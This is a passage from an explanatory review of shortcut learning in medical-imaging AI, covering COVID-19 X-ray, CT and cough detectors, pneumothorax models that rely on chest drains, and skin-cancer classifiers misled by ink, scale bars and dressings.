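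The researchers conclude from this that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the model's performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from sex, projection or positioning.

### Detecting COVID-19 without the lungs

A detector that relies on the lungs should fail when they are blacked out. In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained a network to identify which of four sources an image came from: the GitHub repository, the NIH archive, Stanford's CheXpert or the children's collection. The AUROC for each pair of sources was between 0.92 and 0.999.

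They then trained the network to detect COVID-19 on images with the lungs still hidden. This time, the test images without COVID-19 came from an archive not used in training. The AUROC was 0.68 with NIH as that archive, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with the children's collection.

A score of 0.36 is worse than guessing. The network had probably learned what the other two archives looked like and labelled everything else as COVID-19, including X-rays of children. The COVID-19 repository had no distinctive look because doctors all over the world had contributed to it. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that any study using the repository also report, as a baseline, how well a model can identify an image's source.

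Teixeira and colleagues compared COVID-19 detection on full chest X-rays and on images showing only the lungs. Their best F1 score fell from 0.94 on the full X-rays to 0.83 on the lungs alone. A high F1 score means that a model finds most of the ill patients and is usually right when it flags someone. Maps of the image regions that influenced the full-X-ray models showed that they often relied on printed annotations. The researchers suspect that these included the words "AP Portable", which mark an X-ray taken at the bedside.

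With cropping, the best score for recognising whether an image came from the GitHub repository or the Kaggle competition fell from 0.93 to 0.78, which is still well above chance. Some of the drop in COVID-19 detection may have come from lost medical information, since the crop could exclude the part of the lung that overlaps the heart.

Even inside the lungs, an X-ray's contrast and sharpness depend on the machine and its software. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested for these differences in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, using networks that could not have learned anything about COVID-19. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from Boston, altered the sharpness of half and trained a network to identify the altered images. They did the same for contrast.

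They then applied these networks to COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset. The sharpness network separated COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network scored 0.81. On three other COVID-19 datasets, which medical professionals had curated, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56, so these two shortcuts were nearly absent.

### CT scans

A CT scan combines many X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional image and shows much more of the lung than a plain X-ray, but models trained on CT scans still failed at new hospitals. Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images*, trained the same network on scans from Dallas, China and Iran, separately and in combination.

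Models trained on a single dataset had an AUROC of 0.83 (Dallas), 0.99 (China) and 0.87 (Iran) on new patients from the same dataset. On datasets not used in training, the AUROC was close to 0.5. Training on combined datasets improved performance only on those datasets. A model trained on Dallas and Iran together had an AUROC of 0.94 and 0.93 on those two, but 0.475 on the Chinese scans.

The figures resemble those for X-rays, but the evidence for shortcuts is weaker because Nguyen and colleagues did not test which features the networks used. The data did offer possible shortcuts. In Dallas, the COVID-19 scans were from 2020 and all the others were from 2019. The task also varied by location. All the Iranian patients without COVID-19 had normal lungs, whereas many of the Chinese ones had other kinds of pneumonia. A network that had learned to recognise any lung infection would do well on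 the Iranian data and badly on the Chinese data, even if it ignored scanner marks. The researchers list patient differences, existing illnesses and differences in how the hospitals made the images as possible causes.

*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a study by Silva and colleagues in which a CT model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when it was tested on a different dataset.

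### How common these faults were

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers on machine learning for COVID-19 from chest X-rays or CT that appeared between January 1 and October 3, 2020. They found 2,212 papers and narrowed them to 320 by screening titles, abstracts and then full texts. They kept the 62 that described their methods well enough to be reproduced.

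Reviewers of 62 COVID-19 models judged that none was of potential clinical use. They rated 55 as having a high risk of bias in at least one of four areas (the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis) and the other seven as having an unclear risk. Forty-eight of the studies had only an internal test.

Sixteen of the studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed used the same collection of children aged one to five as patients without COVID-19, and often didn't mention their age. The reviewers also found what they call "Frankenstein" datasets, which were assembled from existing ones and released under new names. A team that combines two of these can end up training and testing on the same images. In one of the 13 studies that reported an external test, the supposedly new dataset already contained the training data.

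Journal articles tend to show unusual or severe cases, so a model trained on their images gets few examples of the early disease that doctors most need help finding.

The review measures the risk that a result is wrong, but it does not show that each model used a shortcut. Its strict inclusion criteria also excluded several papers from leading journals because they did not describe their methods in enough detail. The models in those papers may have been better or worse than the 62 in the review.

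### Listening for COVID-19

COVID-19 detectors scored well on cough recordings as well as chest images. For *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) collected coughs from 5,320 people through a website. Their model had 98.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, according to *A forced cough sound based pulmonary function assessment method*, a later paper on cough analysis. Such a test would have cost almost nothing and needed only a phone.

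A much larger British study, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. The researchers collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for the virus in a laboratory. When they split the participants at random, their best model had an AUROC of 0.846. The AUROC fell to 0.619 on a test set that matched infected and uninfected participants by age, gender and reported symptoms.

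The cause was the way people had joined the study. About 61% of the original volunteers came from a programme that tracked the virus in the community. The other 39% came through the national testing service, and the vast majority of people who used that service took a test because they had symptoms. Participants therefore differed from the general public:

| | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUROC of a yes-or-no question about symptoms |
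|---|---|---|---|
| Study participants | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| General public (illustrative) | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Matched participants | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

Asking participants about their symptoms would thus have worked as well as the audio model. A cough is a real effect of COVID-19, unlike a side marker on an X-ray. But recruitment made the link between symptoms and infection much stronger in the study than in the general public, so a model that detects symptoms performs better in the study than it would in use. It also detects something people already know.

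The researchers then simulated a general population in which 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A simple model that used reported symptoms, age and gender had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model. Combining the two models gave 0.787, a small but statistically significant gain. On another group's recordings, the symptom model also did better than the audio model (0.79 against 0.68).

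Coppock and colleagues also asked whether the remaining 0.619 came from a sound specific to COVID-19. They described the matched recordings using only the 14 main ways in which uninfected people's recordings vary, reasoning that anything a model could still detect from this description was probably not the disease. After they removed the cases that a model classified correctly from the description, the audio model's average of sensitivity and specificity fell to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. This result is suggestive at best, because removing cases that one model gets right leaves harder cases for any other, so some fall was likely whatever the cause.

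The study is strong evidence against the audio tools of the time, partly because the researchers fixed their main analysis plan in advance. They counted 93 published papers reporting that audio could detect COVID-19, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. Matching participants on symptoms would be a sensible first check on any of those results.

### What better data achieved

Detectors worked better at new hospitals when they were trained on people with and without COVID-19 from the same place and time. Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 17,537 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a group of five hospitals in Detroit, in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*. All the patients had an X-ray within a week of a virus test between March and September 2020. The AUROC was 0.82 on patients from the same hospitals the following month, 0.81 in Valencia,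 0.82 in Wisconsin and 0.79 on a dataset from many institutions. The Wisconsin hospitals mostly used a different manufacturer's machines.

In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues compared a Henry Ford model directly with one trained on COVIDx. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia | Many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
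| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing between the two models on internal tests alone would have picked the wrong one. The two training sets were similar in size, so the difference more likely comes from how the researchers collected the data. The Valencia result also helps explain why the Spanish dataset of DeGrave and colleagues failed. Both studies took their Spanish COVID-19 cases from the same regional project, but Zhang and colleagues compared them with patients from the same hospitals and months, while DeGrave and colleagues used an older archive.

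Training on data from a single institution does not guarantee that a model will perform as well on new patients, even at that institution. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023), Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues re-examined a model trained on University of Chicago patients' X-rays, cropped to the lungs. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the original test patients and 0.67 on 5,893 other patients from the same institution, whose X-rays were on average more recent. Limiting the new group to the original dates, or to unvaccinated patients, made almost no difference, and the disease was about as severe in both groups. The researchers suspect overfitting but could not fully explain the drop.

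An AUROC of about 0.8 is modest, but it is probably a more realistic estimate of what a chest X-ray can contribute than the near-perfect scores of 2020. At one fixed threshold, the 2022 Henry Ford model had a specificity of 91% to 95% and a sensitivity of 45% to 52%, so it missed about half of the patients with COVID-19. Even these figures overstate its performance, because the researchers had used another program to remove X-rays that showed no abnormality, and some infected people have normal X-rays.

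Zhang and colleagues say that the model is not good enough to diagnose COVID-19 by itself. They suggest it could help radiologists decide which X-rays to read first, but add that its value can be properly tested only in a prospective study, which runs the model on suspected patients before their virus results are known. Their evaluation and that of Shenouda and colleagues both used stored X-rays, so neither shows whether a detector would improve patients' care. By 2022 there was also less need for a detector, because laboratory and rapid antigen tests were widely available.

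## Do models detect a collapsed lung or the drain used to treat it?

The side markers that COVID-19 detectors wrongly relied on varied between hospitals, so testing at a new hospital could expose the problem. But chest drains look much the same everywhere, so a model that relies on them may still score well at a new hospital.

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure, or arise without an obvious cause. Doctors may just monitor a small pneumothorax, but for a larger one they often insert a drain to let the air out. Without treatment, some forms cause the circulation to collapse, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*.

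At a Munich hospital, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of 90 minutes for a radiologist's report, according to *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021). An experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one, so most of the delay is time spent in a queue. A program could shorten the wait by moving suspicious X-rays to the front, which would mainly help patients who have no drain yet.

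Hospital archives contain mostly treated patients. Someone with a pneumothorax may have one X-ray before a chest drain goes in and several afterwards to check the drain's position and the lung's recovery. In the Munich test images, 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side showed a chest drain, compared with 13% of those without one.

### How a radiologist found the gap

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set's pneumothorax cases for drains and found that 80% had one.

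The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that a good average score hides poor results in an unlabelled subgroup.

The three AUROCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be 0.91, the average of the other two weighted by group size. The comparison groups probably differed somewhat. The gap between the two groups is still credible because other teams have since found it too.

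Overall sensitivity can hide such a failure. Suppose 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and 800 of them have a drain. A model detects 95% of the cases with a drain (760) and 60% of those without (120), so its overall sensitivity is 88%. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the same model would miss 40% of cases. If its developers tested it on a group in which 950 of the 1,000 patients had drains, its overall sensitivity would rise to 93%, although the model would be no better.

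### Other hidden subgroups

A model can do badly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. The Adelaide hip-fracture model, which kept its AUROC of 0.99 after matching, found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of a less common type. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure reflects about four misses. Still, the pattern makes sense because fractures are harder to learn when their signs are faint or there are few training examples.

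Poor labels can have the same effect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on MURA, a public set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for limbs containing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. MURA's labels marked only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease as abnormal. The researchers doubt that this failure matters much to patients, because joint wear is rarely urgent. An undrained pneumothorax, by contrast, can need urgent treatment.

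For the hip and limb X-rays, a radiologist chose the subgroups in advance and labelled them. This takes a lot of work and covers only the subgroups that somebody thinks of. Reviewing a model's errors, as the radiologist did for drains, can reveal unexpected subgroups, but it depends on a person spotting the pattern and may miss rare subgroups.

The researchers also tried an automatic method that used the network's internal features to sort the pneumothorax X-rays into clusters of similar images, then compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the method barely separated the subgroups. Even when it works, someone has to look at the clusters and work out what the images in each have in common.

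*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the details most readily available to developers, so the information hospitals routinely store with an image won't always help identify them.

### Repeating the test, and who labels the drains

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the test with a network trained on up to 24,000 of Stanford's CheXpert X-rays. In one test set, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, while in another, none did. The patients without a pneumothorax had no drains in either set. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on Stanford X-rays, and 0.81 and 0.66 on NIH X-rays. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved the scores but narrowed the gap on Stanford X-rays only from 0.10 to 0.08.

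An earlier abstract from the same group, *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues), reported higher scores for pneumothorax, but they were still lower without drains (0.89) than with them (0.96). It also described a similar problem in mammograms, where a cancer model's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 after the researchers removed images containing text.

Neither the Stanford nor the NIH archive came with drain labels, so each team has had to make them or use another team's. For the Stanford X-rays, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned to recognise drains and labelled images until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain. They released their labels publicly.

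Others have trained a second network to detect drains and used its predictions as labels:

- *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) took drain labels from the text of radiologists' reports in Boston, trained a detector on them and ran it on the NIH X-rays. The results closely matched those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.
- *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained a detector on NEATX, a set of drain labels for part of the NIH archive. It found every drain in its test set, with an accuracy of 97.1%, but the paper warns that its labels for the remaining X-rays may contain errors.
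- *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) started from the students' labels. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, so the researchers kept only X-rays with very high or very low scores and discarded the rest.

Labelling errors mix the two groups, which usually makes the gap look smaller than it is. Keeping only the confident predictions reduces the errors but probably favours X-rays in which the drain is easy to see.

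Pneumothorax models have changed since CheXNet, but researchers are still studying the shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) investigates in which layers of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, such shortcuts emerge.

### Testing with the tubes on the wrong patients

A model may score lower on patients without drains even if it does not rely on the drain. For example, those patients might have smaller pneumothoraces or less reliable labels. A stronger test also includes patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

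Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran CheXNet on such a collection from Munich. The collection contained 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,476 of them with a pneumothorax. Two medical students had marked the tubes and measured each pneumothorax, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases. The AUROC ranges below cover three sizes of pneumothorax.

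| X-rays with a pneumothorax | X-rays without a pneumothorax | CheXNet's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | Without a tube | 0.80–0.88 |
| All | All | 0.72–0.82 |
| Without a tube | With a tube | 0.48–0.59 |

In the bottom row, where relying on the tube would give the wrong answer, CheXNet did little better than chance. Its AUROC was only 0.55 even for pneumothoraces more than 2 cm wide. Size is unlikely to explain the difference between the rows, because large pneumothoraces were about as common among patients with a tube as among those without.

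The same study included 563 X-rays of patients standing in an emergency department, with no tubes or other foreign material. Testing on these X-rays is much closer to how a hospital would use a pneumothorax detector. CheXNet's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for radiology residents and 0.84 for residents in other specialties. Its developers had reported 0.89.

On the same emergency X-rays, however, CheXNet scored higher than its published results for fluid around the lung (0.90 against 0.86) and for pneumonia (0.88 against 0.77). A general problem with the hospital's images would probably have lowered those scores too. Together with the reversed-tube test, this is strong evidence that CheXNet relied on drains or something that closely accompanies them.

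It is harder to separate the effect of the drain from the effects of what accompanies it. Patients with drains tend to be sicker and to have other equipment on or in their bodies. Rueckel and colleagues point out that some of these patients may have had a little leftover air that the X-ray could not show, even though radiologists recorded no pneumothorax. To isolate the drain's effect, researchers would have to edit the drain into or out of the same X-ray, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers.

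### Training without drains, or with the air outlined

Models can detect pneumothorax on X-rays that show no chest drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes two systems developed at a Taipei hospital, trained on 1,571 X-rays from 2015 to 2019 and tested on 1,071 from 2020. Neither set included X-rays with chest drains, and the systems achieved AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98.

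The systems could not have relied on the scanner in any simple way, because 89% of the training X-rays came from Agfa machines and 87% of the test X-rays came from Samsung machines. The researchers had also marked the position of each pneumothorax by hand instead of using labels extracted from reports. They cite an earlier review in which a radiologist agreed with only about 60% of the NIH archive's pneumothorax labels.

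This study shows that an X-ray contains enough information to find most pneumothoraces without a drain as a clue. It does not show how either system would perform on patients with drains. Small pneumothoraces were still difficult to detect. At its chosen threshold, one system found 41% of them and the other 83%.

Rueckel and colleagues kept the X-rays with tubes but trained the model to locate the pneumothorax as well as detect it, so pointing to a tube elsewhere in the chest would count as a mistake. Working with staff from Siemens Healthineers, a maker of medical equipment, they trained it on X-rays in which people had outlined the pocket of air.

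An intermediate version had an AUROC of 0.77 for cases with a tube and 0.60 for cases without. The final version narrowed the gap, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83, but tubes still clearly affected detection of pneumothoraces less than 1 cm wide.

The intermediate version had outlines for 47% of its positive training cases and was trained only on the NIH archive. The final version had outlines for all of its positive cases, and 58% of its training images came from other clinical sites. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the outlines and how much from the added sites. The intermediate version's results do suggest that outlining only some of the cases is not enough. These tests also used the same Munich image collection as the CheXNet benchmark, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

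### Do current products still have the problem?

*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR, for hidden stratification. Most of the researchers worked for the vendor. The product detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters with AUROCs above 0.99. It was worse at judging whether a tube was in the right place (0.86 to 0.91), and it did worst on thin catheters inserted through the arm.

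Tang and colleagues did not test chest drains or compare pneumothorax detection with and without them. Their result is therefore not evidence that models ignore drains, although people sometimes cite results like it as reassurance. A model that recognises tubes this well could also use them as a shortcut.

Overall scores submitted to regulators do not settle the question either, though a very high score limits how bad the problem can be. In July 2026, the US device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared CXRDetectAI, a program that flags urgent chest X-rays. It had found 97.4% of 190 pneumothoraces, so it missed about five. If 38 of the patients had no drain and all five misses were among them, the program would still have found 87% of their pneumothoraces. If only 10 had no drain, it might have found just half.

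It is therefore essential to know how many patients in the test set were untreated. The FDA's rule for this class of software, reprinted in Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, requires enough test cases from subsets defined by "clinically relevant confounders" to measure performance in each. Chest drains are clearly such a confounder.

Developers know about the problem. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained partly on hand-marked X-rays to reduce the known bias from drains. At the vendor's threshold, it found 80% of pneumothoraces in outpatients and 76% in inpatients. A model that depended heavily on drains should do worse in outpatients, who rarely have one, but the sample contained only about five outpatients with a pneumothorax, too few for a reliable comparison. *Impact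 of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* still lists chest tubes among the common causes of false alarms.

The most direct recent evidence comes from a University of Tokyo Hospital study, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026). It tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on patients who also had a CT scan within six hours, which is a much more reliable reference than an X-ray report. The program found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces (68%) on sides of the chest with a tube and 42 of 64 (66%) on sides without one. A detection counted only if the program highlighted an area where the CT scan confirmed air, so marking a tube elsewhere did not count.

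This is a good sign for one product at one hospital, but with so few cases the true gap could still be 15 or 20 percentage points. Drainage also tends to make a pneumothorax smaller, and so harder to see, which could hide some of the benefit a model gets from the tube. Size made a far larger difference in this study. After adjustment for repeated scans of the same patients, CXR-AID found 97% of pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep on CT but only 45% of smaller ones.

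## Do ink marks, rulers and dressings change a skin-cancer classifier's verdict?

A chest drain appears on an X-ray after a doctor has diagnosed a collapsed lung. Rulers and ink marks appear in skin photographs before diagnosis, when a doctor suspects cancer and measures a mole or draws on the skin around it. If a classifier relies on them, its output partly reflects the doctor's suspicion.

### How doctors photograph a suspicious mole

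Skin classifiers are mostly trained to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions such as moles (nevi). They use either clinical images, which are ordinary photographs of what the naked eye sees, or dermoscopic images, which are taken through a lit magnifier held to the skin, called a dermatoscope. According to *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019), dermoscopic images show structures within and beneath the outer layer of skin, and their field of view varies less than that of clinical images.

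Lesion size matters in both kinds of picture. Under the ABCDE guidelines for suspicious lesions (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), a diameter of 6 mm is a warning sign. Dermatology Times reports on a research letter which found that all doctors, including dermatologists, need a ruler to judge diameter accurately. Measurements also help show whether a lesion is growing.

Doctors rarely measure a mole unless it looks suspicious, so rulers appear more often beside cancerous lesions. Ink is also more common around cancers, because surgeons often outline a lesion in gentian violet, a purple dye, before removing it.

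### Where the ruler story comes from

The best-known example of shortcut learning in dermatology is a classifier that seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) at Stanford remarked on this tendency in their own algorithm in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page reply to two letters about automated diagnosis. They attributed it to their data, in which pictures with rulers were more often of malignant lesions.

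The researchers made this observation in passing, without an experiment to test it. They did not report how much a ruler raised a lesion's score, or compare the same lesion with and without one. The observation alone can't establish a shortcut. If 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler were cancers, compared with 20% of the rest, a perfect classifier that did not use rulers would still call 60% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second. To show that the ruler matters, researchers have to compare images of the same lesion that differ only in the ruler.

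Later accounts have dropped the caution of the original remark. Kelly and colleagues present the ruler effect as a study's finding, and cite the Stanford group's 2017 *Nature* paper for it instead of the 2018 reply. The mistake is easy to make because Kuprel, Novoa and Ko worked on both, but it makes a passing remark look like a result from a famous paper. Some popular accounts go further and say the team accidentally built a ruler detector. That can't be right as a description of the 2017 classifier, which learned to sort 127,463 images into 757 disease classes. A ruler might push a prediction towards cancer, but it can't show which of hundreds of diseases a patient has.

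In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gave a version of the ruler story with two clinics. One specialised in cancer and often had rulers in its pictures, the other was a general dermatology clinic, and their cameras differed in quality. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University asks readers to imagine a patient with a smartphone and no ruler. The mechanism is plausible and close to what Zech and colleagues demonstrated with hospitals and pneumonia, but it differs from the Stanford account because the link between rulers and cancer comes from the clinic.

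### Ink on the same moles

Ink has had the controlled test that the ruler story lacks. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without gentian violet marks on the skin. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked pictures by hand. They ran all three sets through a classifier trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and already approved as a medical device in Europe.

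| Pictures of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy in a clinic. The Jerusalem Post mentions a classifier that gave "40% more false positives" on marked skin, which may be a loose description of this study's rise of 38 percentage points.

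The AUROC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores enough to push many more moles over the threshold, but most melanomas still scored above most moles. This AUROC also compares inked lesions only with other inked lesions. If staff inked only some of the moles, a harmless inked mole could score above an unmarked melanoma, and the AUROC would probably fall further.

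The evidence that ink caused the false alarms is strong because each lesion served as its own comparison. Why ink had this effect is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images carried ink more often than moles did, which would make ink a shortcut. Their saliency maps linked the blue marks to the false alarms, but the maps would look much the same if the network had seen hardly any ink in training and mistook it for the blue-grey pigment that some melanomas contain.

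After cropping, the classifier produced even fewer false alarms than it did on the clean pictures. Something else in the surrounding skin may have misled it, or it may work better when the lesion fills the frame.

### Scale bars and dark corners

A scale bar is the dermatoscope's equivalent of a ruler. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions. The mix of lesions and the trial registration match those of the ink study, so the two studies probably used the same lesions, and their results are not independent. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product from the German company FotoFinder, which was trained on more than 150,000 images.

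Without a scale bar in the image, the program found 87.0% of the melanomas, with a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six scale bars cut the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%; at 0%, the program flagged every harmless mole. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUROC, one of them to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing.

In these tests, the classifier found 22 of 23 melanomas without ink and 20 of 23 without a scale bar, and its sensitivity never fell below 87%. The documented harm is therefore false alarms, rather than cancers missed when the ruler is absent, which is the usual worry. With so few melanomas, though, a moderate loss of sensitivity would be hard to detect.

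Two of the six bars caused no significant loss of specificity. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, ran a similar test on the dark edge that a dermatoscope's round tube can leave in a picture. They added small, medium or large dark corners to pictures of 233 lesions. The small and medium corners made little difference, but the large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, or from about 6 false alarms to 21 among 173 benign lesions. The AUROC stayed at 0.96.

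Both 2021 studies tested the same company's product, and the company may have since corrected some of these problems. The studies also show that a buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on marked pictures, because the AUROC alone would have shown the effect of the worst scale bar but not that of the dark corners.

### Pictures with the lesion blacked out

If marks and backgrounds carry information about the diagnosis, a network might classify a lesion even when the lesion is hidden. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested this in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, the large public collection behind most research on skin classifiers, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which teaches doctors to recognise lesions.

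They removed the medical information in steps, and trained and tested a network afresh at each one:

- They first blacked out the inside of the lesion, leaving its outline.
- They then covered the whole lesion with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but still gave away the size.
- Finally, they made every rectangle at least 250 pixels square in a picture 299 pixels square, which hid about 70% of the image and most differences in size.

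Performance dropped at each step but was still well above chance at the last one. A network trained and tested on black images scored exactly 0.5, the expected chance level. The effect also held for networks trained on the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, so an external test would not necessarily have exposed it, perhaps because the two collections were photographed in similar ways.

Bissoto and colleagues call it shocking that the last network beat 157 German dermatologists, who had scored 0.67 on a benchmark of 100 images. But the dermatologists judged different pictures, so the comparison needs care. The Atlas is particularly easy, probably because its editors chose clear teaching examples. A standard seven-point checklist, which adds up points for features of the lesion, scores 0.917 on it.

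The rectangles were not quite airtight, either. A lesion too big for the standard rectangle got a bigger one, so the network could still recognise the largest lesions, and melanomas tend to be large. The strip of skin left at the edges may also show age or sun damage, which do bear on the risk of cancer. The researchers think it unlikely that any useful medical information remained, and blame dataset bias, but they did not identify the feature responsible. (A later audit by Johns Hopkins and the FDA pointed to image size and year of collection as the riskiest attributes in a set of skin images.)

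The experiment has the same limit as Maguolo and Nanni's test on chest X-rays with the lungs hidden. It shows that clues outside the lesion are available, but a network given the whole image may rely on the lesion instead.

A second experiment makes that less reassuring. The researchers gave networks maps of five features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and pigment networks. Adding these maps to the full image did not improve the results, and networks that saw only the maps did worse than those that saw only the skin around the lesion. The maps were fairly crude, which may explain part of this, but it is odd that the surrounding skin was more useful than a map of the signs of cancer.

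### Coloured dressings beside harmless moles

Some marks are associated with a benign diagnosis. In the ISIC data used in *Interpretations Are Useful* (Laura Rieger, Chandan Singh and colleagues, 2020), about half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, a sort of dressing or sticker on the skin near the mole, and none of the malignant images did. A network can therefore learn that a patch means no cancer, which is true of every image with a patch in those data.

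Relying on patches is potentially more dangerous than relying on ink, because it could make a classifier miss a melanoma. A random split can't reveal the problem, because neither the training set nor the test set contains a melanoma with a patch.

Rieger and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for relying on the patches. They marked where the patches were, estimated how much each one contributed to the network's output, and added that amount to the error that training tries to reduce. The penalised network did slightly better than an ordinary one on the full test set and on the test images without patches. A patch can't help on images that have none, so the second improvement probably means the network had learned more about the lesions themselves.

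But the gain was modest, and the method works only for a clue that someone has already noticed and can locate in the image. It would not have helped with whatever clues Bissoto and colleagues' networks were using.

### Too few examples is a different fault

Even without a shortcut, a classifier can fail on a group of patients because its training data included too few of them. Darker skin is the main example in dermatology. Kelly and colleagues note that classifiers that match dermatologists at classifying moles as benign or malignant do worse on skin of colour, and attribute this to open datasets made up mostly of fair-skinned patients. Patients with skin of colour already tend to see a doctor when their skin disease is more advanced, and to have lower survival, than fair-skinned patients. Stanford Medicine's *Revolutionizing melanoma detection through AI* describes one response, a dataset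 of skin cancers across diverse skin tones that Roxana Daneshjou developed to check how fairly models perform.

A model trained on too few pictures of melanoma on dark skin should improve with more of them, but adding pictures from the same clinics, which measure and mark lesions in the same way, will not weaken a shortcut. The FotoFinder program was trained on over 150,000 images and still failed on images with scale bars.

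It isn't always obvious which fault is present. For the inked moles, one could test this by retraining the classifier without any inked pictures. If it had learned to associate ink with melanoma, false alarms should fall. If it had treated an unfamiliar colour as pigment, they should stay the same or rise, and the remedy would be to add inked pictures of harmless moles. Both faults can also occur together. For instance, if most of an archive's pictures of dark skin came from a single cancer clinic, a model might learn too little about patients with dark skin and also link their skin tone with cancer.

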